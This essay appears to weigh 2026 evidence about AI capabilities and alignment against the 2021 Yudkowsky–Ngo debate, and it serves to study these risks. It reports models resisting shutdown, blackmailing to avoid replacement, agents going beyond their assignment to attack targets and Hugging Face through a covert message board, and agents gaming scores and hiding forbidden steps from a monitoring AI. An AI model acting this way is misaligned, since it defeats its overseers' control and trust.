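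Results from inside companies are lower too. The Russian article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports OpenAI's figures for how well its agents do the company's own research work. They completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of tasks that would take four to eight hours, up from 13%. They succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 29% at building environments for training and testing models. OpenAI warned that its staff may have changed which tasks they hand over as the agents improved.

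Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses such data to argue that METR's chart badly overstates the length of tasks AI can do in real work. Naam seems right about the current length, since OpenAI's figures suggest a 50% horizon of only a few hours. But success on the longer tasks nearly tripled in about seven months, so the limit is rising, as Yudkowsky told Ngo it would. AI's success also differs greatly between kinds of work, which favors Ngo, who had warned against lumping abilities together.

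### Mathematics

Both men thought in 2021 that AI might become superhuman at proving theorems without pursuing goals in the world. Yudkowsky thought a shallow AI might even prove the ABC conjecture, a famous problem in number theory.

AI has since improved quickly at mathematics. In July 2025, the best AI solved about 5% of the problems in Tier 4, the hardest level of a problem set called FrontierMath that the research organization Epoch AI maintains. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43 problems and then solved the last one that no AI had solved, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*. In October, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model. Many include proofs in Lean, a language that lets a program check every step, but OpenAI warned in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that the other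 results could contain errors.

The narrow kind of prover that Yudkowsky described exists. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, announced in 2024, combines a network trained on formal proofs with a search like AlphaZero's, and it can't do anything else. But GPT-6 Astra, one of the strongest AI systems at mathematics, is a general model that also writes software and carries out long tasks on a computer. It is also one of the most dangerous AI systems at hacking. OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* that it was the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level of ability in its safety rules on cyberattacks.

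Yudkowsky could say that this is what he meant by red and blue cars, because the same network is good at both. Ngo could answer that OpenAI trained it on both. To find out whether one ability brings the other, somebody would have to train a strong model on mathematics alone and then test it on hacking or persuasion. Companies instead train one model on everything their customers might pay for.

Yudkowsky also told Ngo that an AI with the general intelligence of a village idiot, trained only on subjects like mathematics, would probably not destroy the world, but that he was more concerned about one at Einstein's level. An AI that solves research problems is far above the village idiot in mathematics, and it hasn't tried to take over the world. This is mild evidence for Ngo, and it would be stronger if the same AI were equally good at the rest of a scientist's work.

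### Can AI do alignment research?

Ngo's first candidate for a pivotal act was to have AI make progress on alignment faster than people can. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tried this on ten known problems, such as deception, flattering users by agreeing with their mistakes, and giving in to tricks that get around a model's safety training. (The version on Anthropic's blog has the bolder title *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*.)

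For each problem, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 read the literature, proposed ways to retrain a small model, and tried them out for up to 48 hours. Each attempt had about half an hour of training on one GPU. A separate program then measured how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score the method had closed:

closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

A model that is honest in 40% of cases before training and 70% afterward has closed half the gap to 100%. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of this fraction over three to five tests, so a method that did very well on two tests but closed none of the gap on a third scored zero.

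The agents succeeded on all ten problems. Their best methods also worked on a test the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Twenty-eight people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety spent up to eight hours each developing ideas for seven of the problems. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap on deception, compared with 20% for the people.

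The comparison is unfair to the people, because they couldn't test and revise their ideas. The agents' result is also the best of about 150 attempts, which makes it look better than it is. If 150 methods were equally good and random error typically moved each score by 3 points, the top score would be about 8 points too high. But giving the agents a human idea to start from didn't improve their results, so on problems like these they may not need people to set the direction. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, reported an earlier experiment in which agents also outperformed people at finding ways to train a strong model with supervision from a weaker one.

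Chen and colleagues also tested something close to Yudkowsky's chicken-and-egg problem of needing an aligned AI to align the next one. They had Claude Sonnet 5 write training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had received only part of its alignment training. After about 60 hours, the resulting model scored 65% on an automated audit of its behavior, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. So one AI can do much of the work of correcting a somewhat stronger one, provided people have already chosen which faults to correct and built the tests. However, an AI that was hiding its aims might pass the same audit.

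Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents a harder kind of task, based on the central questions of two unpublished papers. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when data has changed. An agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing time to write a paper on each question. The researchers who wrote the original papers reviewed the agent's papers as they would for a major conference and scored them 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

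The agents did all the engineering without help, which 9 of 11 colleagues surveyed beforehand had not expected. They began with hypotheses much like the authors' own but dropped them after small, weak experiments. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. AI reviewers rejected the drafts about fifteen times, often for the same reasons the human experts gave, and the agents responded by adding qualifications instead of trying something new. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. A rerun of one question with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed in much the same way.

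Over the six days, the agents also increasingly ignored instructions they had acknowledged at the start, such as page limits and rules about how long to explore. This is the best evidence for the kind of agent Ngo described, one that forgets what it is doing. But a software fault restarted one agent 14 times and the other five times, and each restart erased some of the information the agent was working from. The sample is also tiny, the reviewers knew an AI had written the papers, and some of the researchers were already known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without people.

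Soares could point out that the agents failed because they didn't keep trying other routes to their target. This persistence is what he means by wanting something, and on his view, the training that fixes the failure will also make them want things more. Ngo's hope requires an AI that does good research without this persistence. These agents lacked the persistence, but they didn't do good research either, so the result doesn't help decide between the two views.

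Neither experiment tested the kind of research Ngo had in mind. He described alignment as a particularly hard scientific problem, and Yudkowsky replied that it was one only in the sense that it has science in it. Chen's agents could search quickly because a program scored every attempt. Nobody has such a program for aligning an AI more capable than its supervisors. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that much of alignment research consists of vague tasks that are hard to supervise. They write that even if no AI is sabotaging the work, the results may look convincing but contain serious errors that neither people nor other agents notice. Kirgis's reviewers had an easier job because the papers they read were obviously bad.

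### Goals that nobody asked for

Several experiments have tested whether AI resists being stopped. In 2025, Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI abilities, gave language models a series of simple problems and told them partway through that their computer was about to shut down. Some models interfered with the shutdown so they could finish, in a few cases even after being explicitly told to allow it. Researchers at Google DeepMind then found that the models they tested stopped interfering once the instructions clearly said that allowing the shutdown mattered more than finishing the task. A few models still interfered even after Palisade clarified its own instructions in a later version of the experiment.

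This resembles the example of the AI whose only goal is to bring coffee, and it fits Yudkowsky and Soares's argument well. But it also fits a simpler explanation, that the models had two conflicting instructions and guessed wrong about which took priority. The two explanations differ if the shutdown comes after the task is finished, because a model whose only goal was to finish the task would then have no reason to interfere, while one with the goal of continuing to run still would.

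Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (June 2025) reported a more dramatic experiment. It placed 16 models from several companies in an invented firm where they learned they would be replaced, and many tried to blackmail the person responsible. Claude Opus 4 did so in 55% of the runs in which it stated that the situation was real, and in about 7% of those in which it stated that it was being tested. If models were only acting out a familiar story, they should resort to blackmail at least as often when they think the story is invented. But what a model writes about its situation doesn't always drive its behavior, and the scenario left the models few other ways to protect their position.

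Newer models do such things in more realistic settings. The UK's AI Security Institute tested GPT-6 Astra before its release in a simulated network, with some of OpenAI's safeguards switched off. In 29% of runs, it attacked targets outside its assignment. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6%, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*.

The most serious case was the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, which happened during OpenAI's test of its agents' hacking skills. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR judged that they were mainly trying to learn how the test's scoring program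 worked, not to steal the answers.

The incident very clearly illustrates Yudkowsky's claim that an AI with a hard goal finds strategies its makers didn't intend. Nobody told the agents to cooperate or to attack another company. Ngo could answer that they had been assigned to hack, and that they were seeking information about a test, not lasting power. The incident also gave people a warning they survived, as Shah and Christiano expected from weaker systems. But the warning came late, since OpenAI didn't trace the attack to its own agents until four days after Hugging Face had made it public.

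### Planning, high scores and imitation

Researchers have three main explanations for this behavior. The AI may be choosing actions for their outcomes, as Yudkowsky predicted. Its training may have taught it to do whatever raises its score. Or it may be imitating human text, which includes many stories about machines that refuse to be switched off.

Imitation is the weakest explanation for the Hugging Face attack, since METR traced the agents' efforts to the scoring of that particular test. It remains plausible for the blackmail experiment, whose plot resembles fiction. Training for high scores explains the attack well, and it also explains some of the cheating that Chen and colleagues found in 39 of their agents' 1,601 attempts. In most of these cases, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to score higher by chance, but in eight it tried to disguise a forbidden step from the AI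 that reviewed its plans.

Kirgis and colleagues used the same model and found no significant cheating of this kind, but their two main runs are too few to show that agents cheat when they have a number to raise and behave honestly when people will judge the work. If an agent cheats in 2.4% of attempts, the chance of seeing no cheating in two attempts is about 95%. This comparison is rough because the two runs were much longer than Chen's attempts.

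An AI can learn to plan from being rewarded for results, so training for scores isn't really a rival explanation to planning. The two explanations differ about what the plans aim at. An AI whose plans aim at a high score should stop pursuing them once nothing is being scored, whereas one with lasting aims of its own should take an opportunity to gain influence even when doing so helps neither the task nor the score. In most of these experiments, the misbehavior also helped the AI finish its task, raise its score or stay in use, so the results don't show which explanation is right.

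What developers should do depends on the cause. If it is scoring, they can change what they reward, as MONA does, or give clearer instructions, which stopped most of the interference with shutdown. Ngo's hope that people can use fairly capable AI safely for a while would then be reasonable. If AI is acquiring aims that persist when nobody is scoring it, the same changes might only teach it to behave well while it is being scored. Either way, the 2021 argument about planning applies to an agent that is pursuing a score. Such an agent will treat its operators as an obstacle whenever they keep it from a higher score, and the agents of 2026 are already capable enough to cause real damage by doing so.
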